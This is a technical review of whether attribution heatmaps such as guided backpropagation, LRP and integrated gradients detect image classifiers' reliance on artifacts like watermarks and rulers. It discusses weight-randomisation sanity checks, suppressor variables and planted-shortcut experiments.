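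In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the image. The network's filters respond to edges and other particular patterns, so flat patches drop out of the heatmap and the background disappears. The resulting heatmap hardly depends on the label, even though it looks like attention to the object. Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the layers after them, and the heatmap stayed almost the same. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the gradient changed a lot but the guided backpropagation heatmap hardly changed. A ruler is full of sharp edges, so guided backpropagation would probably highlight it even if the final layers gave it no weight in the diagnosis.

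Some versions of LRP have a related problem. LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions, so each layer mixes only positive amounts, and repeated mixing evens them out. For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split between left and right is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4. The label being explained determines only where the relevance starts, so after enough layers the choice of label has almost no effect on the heatmap.

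Sixt and colleagues proved that such a chain of layers converges to a single pattern under fairly general conditions, and measured this convergence in real networks. In VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. The commonly used setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. The basic LRP rule did not, because it keeps negative contributions mixed with positive ones. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline, converged only when they separated its positive and negative scores.

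Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend a mixture of rules, with a basic-type rule for the last layers and an αβ rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the mixture's heatmaps did change with the weights, but mainly in how strong whole areas were, while the detail inside them stayed the same. This may be enough for an artifact share, which depends on how much relevance a region gets and not on its detail. But on ResNet-50, a deeper network, the mixture did not prevent the convergence. A paper that reports a share computed "with LRP" therefore has to name the rule and the network for readers to tell whether the share could have depended on the label.

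### Objections to the test

A heatmap can also stay the same because the trained and the random network both respond to the right part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A correct heatmap highlights the digit, and a random network's heatmap may well too. Many ImageNet photographs have a single centred object and might cause the same problem.

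They therefore designed tasks in which a random network's heatmap should be wrong. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Photographs of a mole next to a ruler resemble these two-object images more than they resemble single digits, so a method that fails on ImageNet may still work on such photographs.

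Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on weight-randomisation tests. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures one after another, these methods were better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the output. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they give two reasons why the tests conflict.

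One problem with this test is that its similarity measures favour noisy heatmaps. SSIM contains the covariance of the two heatmaps, which is zero on average if they are unrelated. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time, without using the model, would therefore score close to zero similarity, which the test counts as a nearly perfect result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so heatmaps based on them get some of this advantage too.

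The other reason is that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether or not its weights are random, and a correct heatmap should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to the next unit is at most about 3%. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising one layer may barely affect the output, and a heatmap that changed completely would then be wrong.

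Several members of this team developed LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the argument about noise follows from the formula for SSIM, and Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration supports it, since random heatmaps scored close to zero. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap has to depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

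### Repaired tests and recent results

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways. One, *Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomisation test), averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the layers starting from the input. Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse and hardly affected LRP or guided backpropagation. But the SSIM gap between the best and worst methods on VGG-16 shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

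*Efficient MPRT* sorts a heatmap's scores into bins, calculates their entropy (a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins), and records how much this rises when the whole network is randomised, instead of comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), reversing the original ranking. However, in some settings a random heatmap still ranked above LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The entropy also ignores where the scores are, so all the attribution could move from a ruler to a mole without changing it.

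Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the randomisation tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across settings, and the efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest gain. The heatmaps from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test only requires randomisation to have some effect.

Researchers still run the test, and its result can still depend on how they measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared an LRP variant's heatmaps before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation 0.99, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a whole vision transformer and tested several methods, including RISE, which scores pixels by masking the image at random. The RISE heatmaps before and after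 had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which looks like a complete failure, but their rank correlation was −0.08 and their highest-scoring tenths overlapped by 10%, as expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps get high cosine similarities almost automatically. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and cites Binder and colleagues.

Guided backpropagation is also still disputed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives it as the example of a method that fails the check. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that methods in this family have nonetheless helped people find spurious correlations. It argues that their heatmaps display the input information a network uses rather than score the inputs. If that is right, dividing the sum of the heatmap values inside a mask by the total has no clear meaning for these methods.

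Few researchers dispute that a heatmap should depend on the model's weights. But there is strong evidence against ranking attribution methods by how much their heatmaps change when the weights are randomised, and no revised version of the test has yet produced a ranking that holds across networks and datasets.

### The share on a randomised copy

All of these tests compare whole heatmaps, but the artifact's share depends only on how much attribution falls inside the artifact and how much falls outside. If randomisation shuffles the scores within the ruler and, separately, the scores outside it, the rank correlation can fall sharply while the share stays the same. Integrated gradients may come close to this. Randomisation scrambles the signs of its scores but largely preserves the pattern of their absolute values, so a researcher could cite the low signed correlation as a pass and then report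 a share computed from absolute scores that barely depends on the weights.

It is therefore better to compute the share itself on a copy of the model with all its weights randomised and everything else kept the same, and to repeat this with several sets of random weights.

The result will usually not be zero, or even equal to the ruler's share of the area. Suppose the ruler covers 4% of the image and has an average brightness of 0.9, while the rest of the image averages 0.3. If a random network's gradients are about equally large everywhere, gradient times input gives the ruler an absolute share of

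(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.3) = 11%

Brightness alone gives the ruler an area-normalised share of 2.8. A trained classifier with a share of 12% would appear to concentrate on the ruler, but almost all of that share would come from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier had learned.

Net scores are a poor choice here because positive and negative scores in a random network often nearly cancel. Some methods may give no share at all. In *Playing the network backward*, the output of a completely randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the regions of the image. LIME and KernelSHAP score regions by hiding them, so they returned the same value everywhere.

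*FedXCrop* (2026) reports such a check alongside a measure of how often a crop-disease classifier's heatmaps point to the diseased part of a leaf. SmoothGrad scored higher than Grad-CAM on that measure. But after the classifier's top two blocks were randomised, SmoothGrad's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper tells readers to interpret SmoothGrad's localisation scores with this in mind. Some of that similarity may be legitimate by Binder and colleagues' argument, because the lower layers were still trained. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM, which is much weaker evidence against SmoothGrad.

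If the share of heatmap attribution on the artifact hardly falls when the weights are randomised, that share is not evidence that the model relies on the artifact. The model may still rely on it, since a trained network and a random one can have the same share for different reasons.

A large change in the heatmaps when the weights are randomised is at most necessary for a method to measure shortcut reliance. Suppose a method's heatmaps change with the weights, and we flip each one from left to right. The flipped heatmaps depend on the weights just as much, so they do equally well in the test, but a ruler on the left now gets the scores of whatever is on the right. Real methods make subtler errors. A cell of a Grad-CAM heatmap can cover both the end of a ruler and the edge of a mole, so attribution that belongs to the mole ends up inside the ruler's mask. And if either a horse or a tag is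 enough for a classifier, occlusion gives the tag beside a horse a score of zero. That score follows from the trained weights but misses the classifier's reliance on the tag.

A method can also pass the weight-randomisation check and do badly on another. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomising the weights changed the heatmaps moderately to strongly, but shuffling the image's pixels changed most gradient-based heatmaps only slightly.

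Randomising the weights also removes more than a learned reliance on rulers. Training gives a network filters that respond to sharp edges, and these can raise a ruler's share well above its share in the random copy, even if the final layers ignore rulers. A network trained on shuffled labels is a closer comparison, because it has learned filters but has had no chance to learn that rulers go with melanoma. This comparison is still imperfect, since a network that has to memorise individual photographs might recognise some of them by their rulers.

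## Does a large share on the artifact show that the model relies on it?

A fairer comparison for a suspect classifier is a network trained on the same task and photographs, but with the artifact equally common under every label. This network has learned useful filters, and many of its training images contained the artifact, but the artifact never helped predict the label. If its heatmaps put about as much attribution on the artifact as the suspect classifier's do, a large share isn't evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues ran this experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, with a watermark as the artifact.

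### One watermark, three training sets

They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made a light, translucent watermark of a logo and a line of text, which covers 12.1% of a picture. In the *confounded* training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the *balanced* set, half of each had it, and in the third set no picture did. For each set they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They then tested every network on three sets of new pictures, watermarked in the same proportions as the training sets. The table gives the AUC for ranking dogs above cats.

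| Training set | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The three tests used the same photographs and differed only in the watermarks, so the confounded networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 because the watermark no longer went with dogs. This is good evidence that they had learned a shortcut. The shortcut was only partial, since the animals were still better evidence of the label than the watermark was. A rule that uses only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded test, whereas the networks that never saw a watermark reached 0.90 from the photographs alone.

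The balanced networks scored almost the same however the watermarks were distributed. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, and worst when they appeared mostly on dogs. Perhaps the unfamiliar logo shifted their predictions slightly toward cats, but these scores varied a good deal between networks.

### The shares barely differ

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five attribution methods, four of which came up earlier. The fifth, Deconvolution, is closely related to guided backpropagation. The table gives the average area-normalised share on pictures with the watermark.

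| Training set | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

On the versions without the watermark, the same area had a share of about 1.0 to 1.2 in every case. The share therefore rose whenever the watermark was visible, whatever the network had learned about it. With integrated gradients, the watermark got about 22% of the attribution in the confounded networks, 20% in the balanced ones and 29% in the networks that had never seen it.

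Inferring a shortcut would have been correct for only the first of these three figures. The figure that looks most alarming comes from networks that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues found that the presence of the watermark in the picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the shares, depending on the attribution method. The type of training the network had received, confounded or balanced, explained 2 to 3%.

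I think the second figure makes the heatmaps look somewhat worse than they are. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, so the large difference between the two versions outweighs every other source of variation. The published averages and standard errors imply that on watermarked pictures alone, the training explained roughly 10 to 20% of the variation. The confounded networks also had a higher average share than the balanced networks with all five methods, as expected if the share reflects reliance at all. But the significance tests treat pictures as the sample and average over only five networks per training set, so it is less clear how consistently one confounded network would score above one balanced network.

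Even so, a share of 1.8 means little without the 1.7 for comparison, and the choice of reference model matters too. Networks that had never seen the watermark had a share of 2.4, so a researcher who used them as the reference might conclude that the confounded networks relied on the watermark less than normal. But part of the 2.4 probably comes from the watermark being new to those networks, so the better reference is a network trained with the artifact present but unrelated to the label.

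### Edges and brightness

If what the networks learned explains so little of the share on the watermark, the picture itself must explain most of the rest. Clark and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of a Laplace filter, which subtracts the values of a pixel's four neighbours from four times the pixel's own value. Its output is zero where the picture is flat and large at sharp edges. The filter uses no network, yet its output had an average share of 1.7 on the watermark. The raw pixel values, used as a heatmap, had a share of 1.4.

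A light logo with sharp lettering is both bright and full of edges. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, the team reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and retrained all the networks. The pictures still showed the same things, and the networks did about as well as before. The confounded networks' score again fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on the balanced test.

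The heatmaps changed a lot. With LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, the watermark's area now received a smaller share when the watermark was present, for all three training sets. With integrated gradients, the share was smaller in the confounded and balanced networks and not visibly different in the third group. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area a larger share when the watermark was present.

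Most of this follows from the formulas. Integrated gradients gives small scores to pixels close to the baseline, here zero. Zero is black under the usual code, so a light watermark is far from the baseline, but reversing the code makes zero white and puts the watermark close to it. LRP-ε has the same weakness. LRP-αβ is harder to explain because it belongs to the same family as LRP-ε, yet its scores moved in the opposite direction.

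So the same property of a method can cause a false alarm under one colour code and a miss under the other. Integrated gradients allows a quick check for this on a trained model, because reversing the code is mathematically the same as replacing a black baseline with a white one. If the share on a white hospital tag drops sharply with the white baseline, most of it came from the tag's brightness.

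A second experiment used an artifact that has no outline. The team took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each kind and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on the confounded set relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC was 0.97 on confounded pictures and 0.64 on balanced ones.

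The measure here was the attribution on the lightness channel relative to the average of all three channels. Four of the five methods gave brightened pictures a higher value and darkened pictures a lower one, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. But a network that uses darkness as a sign of an animal should give lightness more weight in dark pictures as well as bright ones. Deconvolution came closest to showing this pattern. Its values hardly changed for the balanced and baseline networks, and rose slightly for both kinds of altered picture in the confounded networks. This is surprising because deconvolution is so similar to guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely change when a network's final layers are randomised. The result is a reason not to reject a method because of a single test.

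### How far the result reaches

The study took absolute values of all scores, which may have hidden a real difference. In a confounded network the watermark is evidence for "dog", so its pixels should tend to have positive scores when the heatmap explains that label, while in a balanced network they should have no consistent sign. A share computed from positive scores for "dog" might therefore separate the two groups better, but Clark and colleagues didn't report one.

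Clark and colleagues also left every method at its default settings. The choice of baseline alone can matter a lot, as Arras and colleagues found for integrated gradients. Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method requires pictures whose correct heatmap is already known, which people searching for unknown shortcuts don't have. That is a fair reply for discovery, but it is less persuasive for measuring a known artifact, because a researcher can build a small test set with a pasted watermark and tune on that.

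All the networks had the same fairly small design. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, covered three designs and found that popular methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors. It also found heatmaps differed greatly between designs, so the exact shares in the cat and dog experiment probably don't apply to other networks.

The watermark was also only a partial shortcut. If it had appeared on every dog and no cat, the confounded networks might have relied on it almost entirely, and their share of attribution on the watermark might have stood out clearly.

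The original horse pictures suggest that a large share on the artifact can show that the model relies on it. The copyright tag dominated the heatmap of the Fisher vector classifier but not that of the deep network. The tag was equally bright and sharp-edged for both, so its appearance can't explain the difference. The comparison is weak because the two classifiers differed in much more than their reliance on the tag, but it suggests that the heatmaps contained some information about what each classifier had learned.

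Some of these false alarms may be partly correct. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark changed their output, and by the definition of reliance they relied on it somewhat. Their large share on the watermark is misleading as evidence of a learned shortcut, but it may partly reflect this effect. The balanced networks are a clearer example of a false alarm because their accuracy barely depended on the watermark, though they might still have used it in some way.

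### Inputs that help without being informative

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in patients who may have eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 could therefore come from a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate or a diabetic patient who ate nothing. The doctor cannot predict diabetes from breakfast alone, but has to subtract its effect from the reading to make a good prediction.

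An input like this is called a *suppressor variable*. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it improves predictions by letting the model remove noise from another input.

The simplest version comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine one sensor that picks up a signal of interest z mixed with a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor that picks up only the disturbance:

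x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

The label depends only on z, which is 1 or −1, and the disturbance d is independent of z. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label. But the best model, f(x) = x₁ − x₂, still uses x₂, because subtracting it cancels the disturbance and leaves exactly z.

For this model, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and the basic LRP rule all give the same scores, namely x₁ for the first input and −x₂ for the second. Here is what happens for a few values of d when z is 1:

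| d | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Share of x₂, absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 43% |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

When z and d are both 1, a third of the absolute attribution falls on x₂, which carries no information about the label. Counting only positive scores would reduce that share to zero, but it wouldn't help in the last row, where the disturbance cancels the signal in the first sensor and all of the attribution goes to x₂.

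Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs doesn't help either. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is correlated but unequal in size. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has almost none. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, but only by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

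A translucent watermark can act as d. Pixels where it covers a dog's fur contain the dog plus the watermark, like x₁, while pixels where it covers plain background contain little besides the watermark, like x₂. A network could use the background pixels to work out what the watermark added to the fur pixels and subtract it. Clark and colleagues suggest that networks trained on balanced watermarks may do this.

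### The statistical association property

The critics have made this a formal requirement called the *statistical association property*. An attribution method has this property if it gives a nonzero score only to inputs that are statistically associated with the label. In the example above, such a method must give x₂ a score of zero.

Most methods don't have it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a slightly more general problem, in which x₁ and x₂ have correlated noise and only x₁ contains the signal. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model weights the inputs in the ratio

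w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

So the uninformative input gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated at all. In one of the paper's illustrations (c = 0.8, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5), the ratio is about −1.01, so the two weights are nearly equal in size. The gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all therefore assign importance to the uninformative input. *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment by much the same group, found that most of the methods it tested couldn't distinguish important inputs from suppressors.

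A common way to check heatmaps has the same limitation. *Pixel flipping* removes the inputs with high scores and measures how much worse the predictions get. Removing x₂ from the example leaves x₁ = z + d, where the disturbance d is no longer cancelled, so the predictions get worse and the high score for x₂ looks correct.

Some methods pass, including *Pattern*, which Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the example, the output z covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Wilming and colleagues note that the successful methods all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. Their analysis covers one linear problem with a perfectly uninformative suppressor, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uninformative.

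### Is it a mistake to score a suppressor?

The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂. If we change x₂ and keep x₁ fixed, the output changes by the same amount. A method that reports this dependence describes the calculation correctly.

But nobody can add a heartbeat to only one sensor. If d changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give this as a case where it is unclear what "using a feature" means. For artifacts, the definition of reliance resolves this ambiguity. Pasting a translucent watermark onto a picture changes every pixel it covers, both fur and background, which corresponds to changing d. If a network subtracts the watermark perfectly, the insertion test gives Δ = 0, so the network doesn't rely on the watermark even if a heatmap puts a third of its attribution there.

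Defenders of attribution methods would say the critics are asking for something else. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who include the two inventors of SHAP, distinguish two versions of the Shapley value. One fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones and gives zero to any input the model ignores. The other fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones, so it also reflects correlations in the data. They argue that the first is right for explaining a model and the second for learning about the world.

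To support this, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings from the first version. In another example, a mortality model didn't have body mass index as an input, but the second version still assigned it credit because it was correlated with the model's inputs.

That seems right, and it rules out the second version for measuring reliance on an artifact. A hospital tag that is merely correlated with signs of pneumonia could get a large score from the second version even if the network used only the lungs. But the first version gives x₂ a third of the attribution, and the second doesn't reliably fix this. In the last row of the table, where x₁ is 0, the second version splits the credit equally between the two inputs (assuming that d is as likely to be 1 as −1). Neither version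 shows whether a model has learned a shortcut.

Another reply is that suppressors rarely matter much in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, added an artificial signal to some of them, and trained linear classifiers to detect it. They then checked which electrodes had large weights. Electrodes without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and they rarely ranked in the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, which is close to what the critics recommend, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

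The result comes from one patient and a simulated signal, but it agrees with the arithmetic. If d is only 0.1 in the example, the share of x₂ is 8%. This is less reassuring for artifacts, which can be large disturbances. Clark and colleagues' watermark had an opacity of up to 80%.

The statistical association property can also rule out inputs that help determine the label if it is applied to one input at a time. Suppose the label is 1 when two fair coins land the same way up and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe, though critics themselves, accept that looking at inputs one by one misses such interactions. Their version of the Shapley value handles the breakfast example correctly, but it requires a diagram of what causes what in the data. A researcher might be able to draw a crude diagram for a ruler or a watermark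 whose origin is known, but it is hard to see how to draw one for the rest of a photograph.

It is unclear how much suppression contributed to the shares in the cat and dog experiment. If it had been the main cause, the balanced networks, which had the chance to learn to subtract the watermark, should have had higher shares than the networks that had never seen it, but their shares were lower with all five methods. The appearance of the watermark explains those results better. The experiment did not show whether suppression can also cause false alarms.

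The distinction matters in practice because a shortcut is a reason to retrain a model and suppression usually isn't. The balanced networks did equally well with and without watermarks. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark for suppression would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate.

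## Do heatmaps find shortcuts that experimenters have planted in images?

The watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment was only a partial shortcut, and heatmaps may do better when the artifact almost entirely determines the model's output. Several groups have tested this by adding an artifact to training images with one label, training a model, confirming that it relies on the artifact, and checking whether the heatmap highlights it. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly used convolutional networks, then the standard design. There is less evidence on newer designs.

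### Making sure that the model uses the artifact

An experimenter who pastes an artifact into an image knows exactly which pixels belong to it, but is less certain whether the model uses them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. A network trained on these pictures was highly accurate with the animals alone, the backgrounds alone or both together. A heatmap that highlighted the dog may therefore have been right, although the experiment's designers expected a correct heatmap to highlight only the background.

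They raise a similar objection against *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which compared heatmaps between models that were supposed to rely on a feature to different degrees. Yang and Kim found some attribution methods more prone to false alarms than others, but a model could have ignored a feature that they counted as important.

One solution is to measure reliance after training. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) do this with a *spurious score* in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that lack the artifact and that the model does not assign to the artifact's label, add the artifact, and record the fraction that the model now assigns to that label. They classify a model as reliant if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every label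 and every artifact in the study.

This is an insertion test that counts changed answers instead of averaging Δ(x). The wide gap between the two thresholds separates the groups clearly, but it excludes models that rely moderately on the artifact. A model can still count as normal if its output changes a little when the artifact appears, as long as its answer rarely changes.

The other solution is to make the artifact the only feature that predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues keep each image's original label with probability r and otherwise swap it for the other label. Then they add the artifact to all images with one of the new labels. If r is 0.5, nothing in the original image predicts the new label. A network that ignores the artifact would be right about half the time, and its chance of getting 190 out of 200 test images right is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using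 the artifact.

Even then, the correct heatmap may highlight an unexpected region. Suppose a watermark is at the top of pictures with one label and at the bottom of pictures with the other. A network could use only the top edge and predict the second label when the watermark is missing there. A heatmap that highlights an empty top edge would then be correct, so the mask has to include both edges. Cutting a dog out of a picture can also leave a dog-shaped hole, which reveals what was removed.

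### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in three sets of images. These were X-rays of children's hands labeled by five stages of development, X-rays of knees labeled by five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, they paired the artifact with the label "pre-puberty". They trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-50, and computed heatmaps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

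They compared whole heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM), one of the measures from the weight-randomisation tests, rather than calculating an artifact share. As a rough guide, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" heatmap in this table puts all its attribution on the artifact.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Desired value |
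|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant model on an image with the artifact, and the ideal heatmap | High |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal model, both on an image without the artifact | Low |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal model, both on an image with the artifact | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on an image with the artifact, and the ideal heatmap | Low |

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

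| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Reliance on the tag raised the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal one by only 0.09 for the gradient and 0.21 for integrated gradients. When the tag was in the image, the reliant models' heatmaps were fairly similar to the ideal (first row), and guided backpropagation did best. But the heatmaps of normal models, whose answers the tag rarely changed, also had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal.

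On the dog photographs, even this difference nearly disappeared. The heatmaps' similarity to the ideal was 0.71 to 0.88 for reliant models and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. With the plain gradient, the normal models' heatmaps were closer to the ideal than the reliant models' (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag in such a heatmap was therefore almost no evidence of whether the model relied on the tag.

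A good method should also produce heatmaps that differ most between a model that relies on the tag and a normal model when the tag is in the image, because the tag then determines only the first model's answer. But for three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps were more similar with the tag (0.51 to 0.55) than without it (0.35 to 0.39), probably because the sharp-edged tag attracted attribution in both.

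The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret because the published tables include no baseline from pairs of normal models. A similarity of 0.35 means that the two models' heatmaps differed considerably on ordinary images. Gradients are noisy, though, and two normal models with different starting weights might have equally dissimilar heatmaps, so the difference may not be a useful warning of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the model's reliance on the tag when the tag is missing from the image.

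The SSIM scale is also questionable. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same measures to invented heatmaps for a model that relies on a stripe. The ideal heatmap scored 1.000 for a known signal, but pure noise scored 0.965. In Adebayo and colleagues' own check, two random images had a similarity close to zero, so the scale apparently depends on how researchers prepare the heatmaps. The differences between reliant and normal models within the 2022 study are therefore more informative than the values.

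For the blurred background, heatmaps from the models that relied on it had a similarity to the ideal of only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays, and no more than 0.35 on any task. However, another table in the paper's appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands. The paper's text and conclusions match the low figures, but the size of the failure is uncertain.

A heatmap gives only a location. That is enough to identify a tag, because the tag is the only thing there, but blur is harder to identify. If a model relies on background blur, even a perfect heatmap would only highlight the background, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model uses the scenery rather than its sharpness.

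The heatmap also has to explain the right label. The paper's advice is to choose an image that contains the suspected artifact and explain the label that the artifact accompanied in training. A tag that raises the score for "pre-puberty" may not affect the score for "late puberty", so a correct heatmap for "late puberty" might not highlight the tag, even though the tag determined the model's answer.

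### The share on a region that the network has to use

Zhou and colleagues did calculate the artifact share, using absolute scores. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on images of two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern. Before training, they replaced the labels with coin flips. The artifact was a watermark, a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels. In 70% of the runs, the network exceeded 95% accuracy. Because only the artifact predicted the label, nearly all of the attribution should have been in the artifact's region, whatever the region's size.

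None of the five attribution methods consistently found the planted shortcuts. Gradient SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the shortcut regions, which covered 40% of the image. Its area-normalised share was therefore 1.7, out of a maximum of 2.5 for regions of that size. Attribution spread evenly over the image would have placed 40% in those regions, so Gradient SHAP closed only about half of the gap between 40% and 100%. The other 31% of its attribution was on pixels that could not help the network predict the label.

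The watermark region often received a larger share of the heatmap's attribution in images with a watermark than in images without one, even though the region was equally informative in both. The network probably detects the watermark and defaults to the other label when there is none. A low share in unmarked images is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the watermark.

With Gradient SHAP, larger watermarks had a higher share, even though every network had to use the watermark whatever its size. The measure may therefore understate reliance on small artifacts, which people are also most likely to overlook. For the other artifacts and methods, the share did not consistently rise with visibility.

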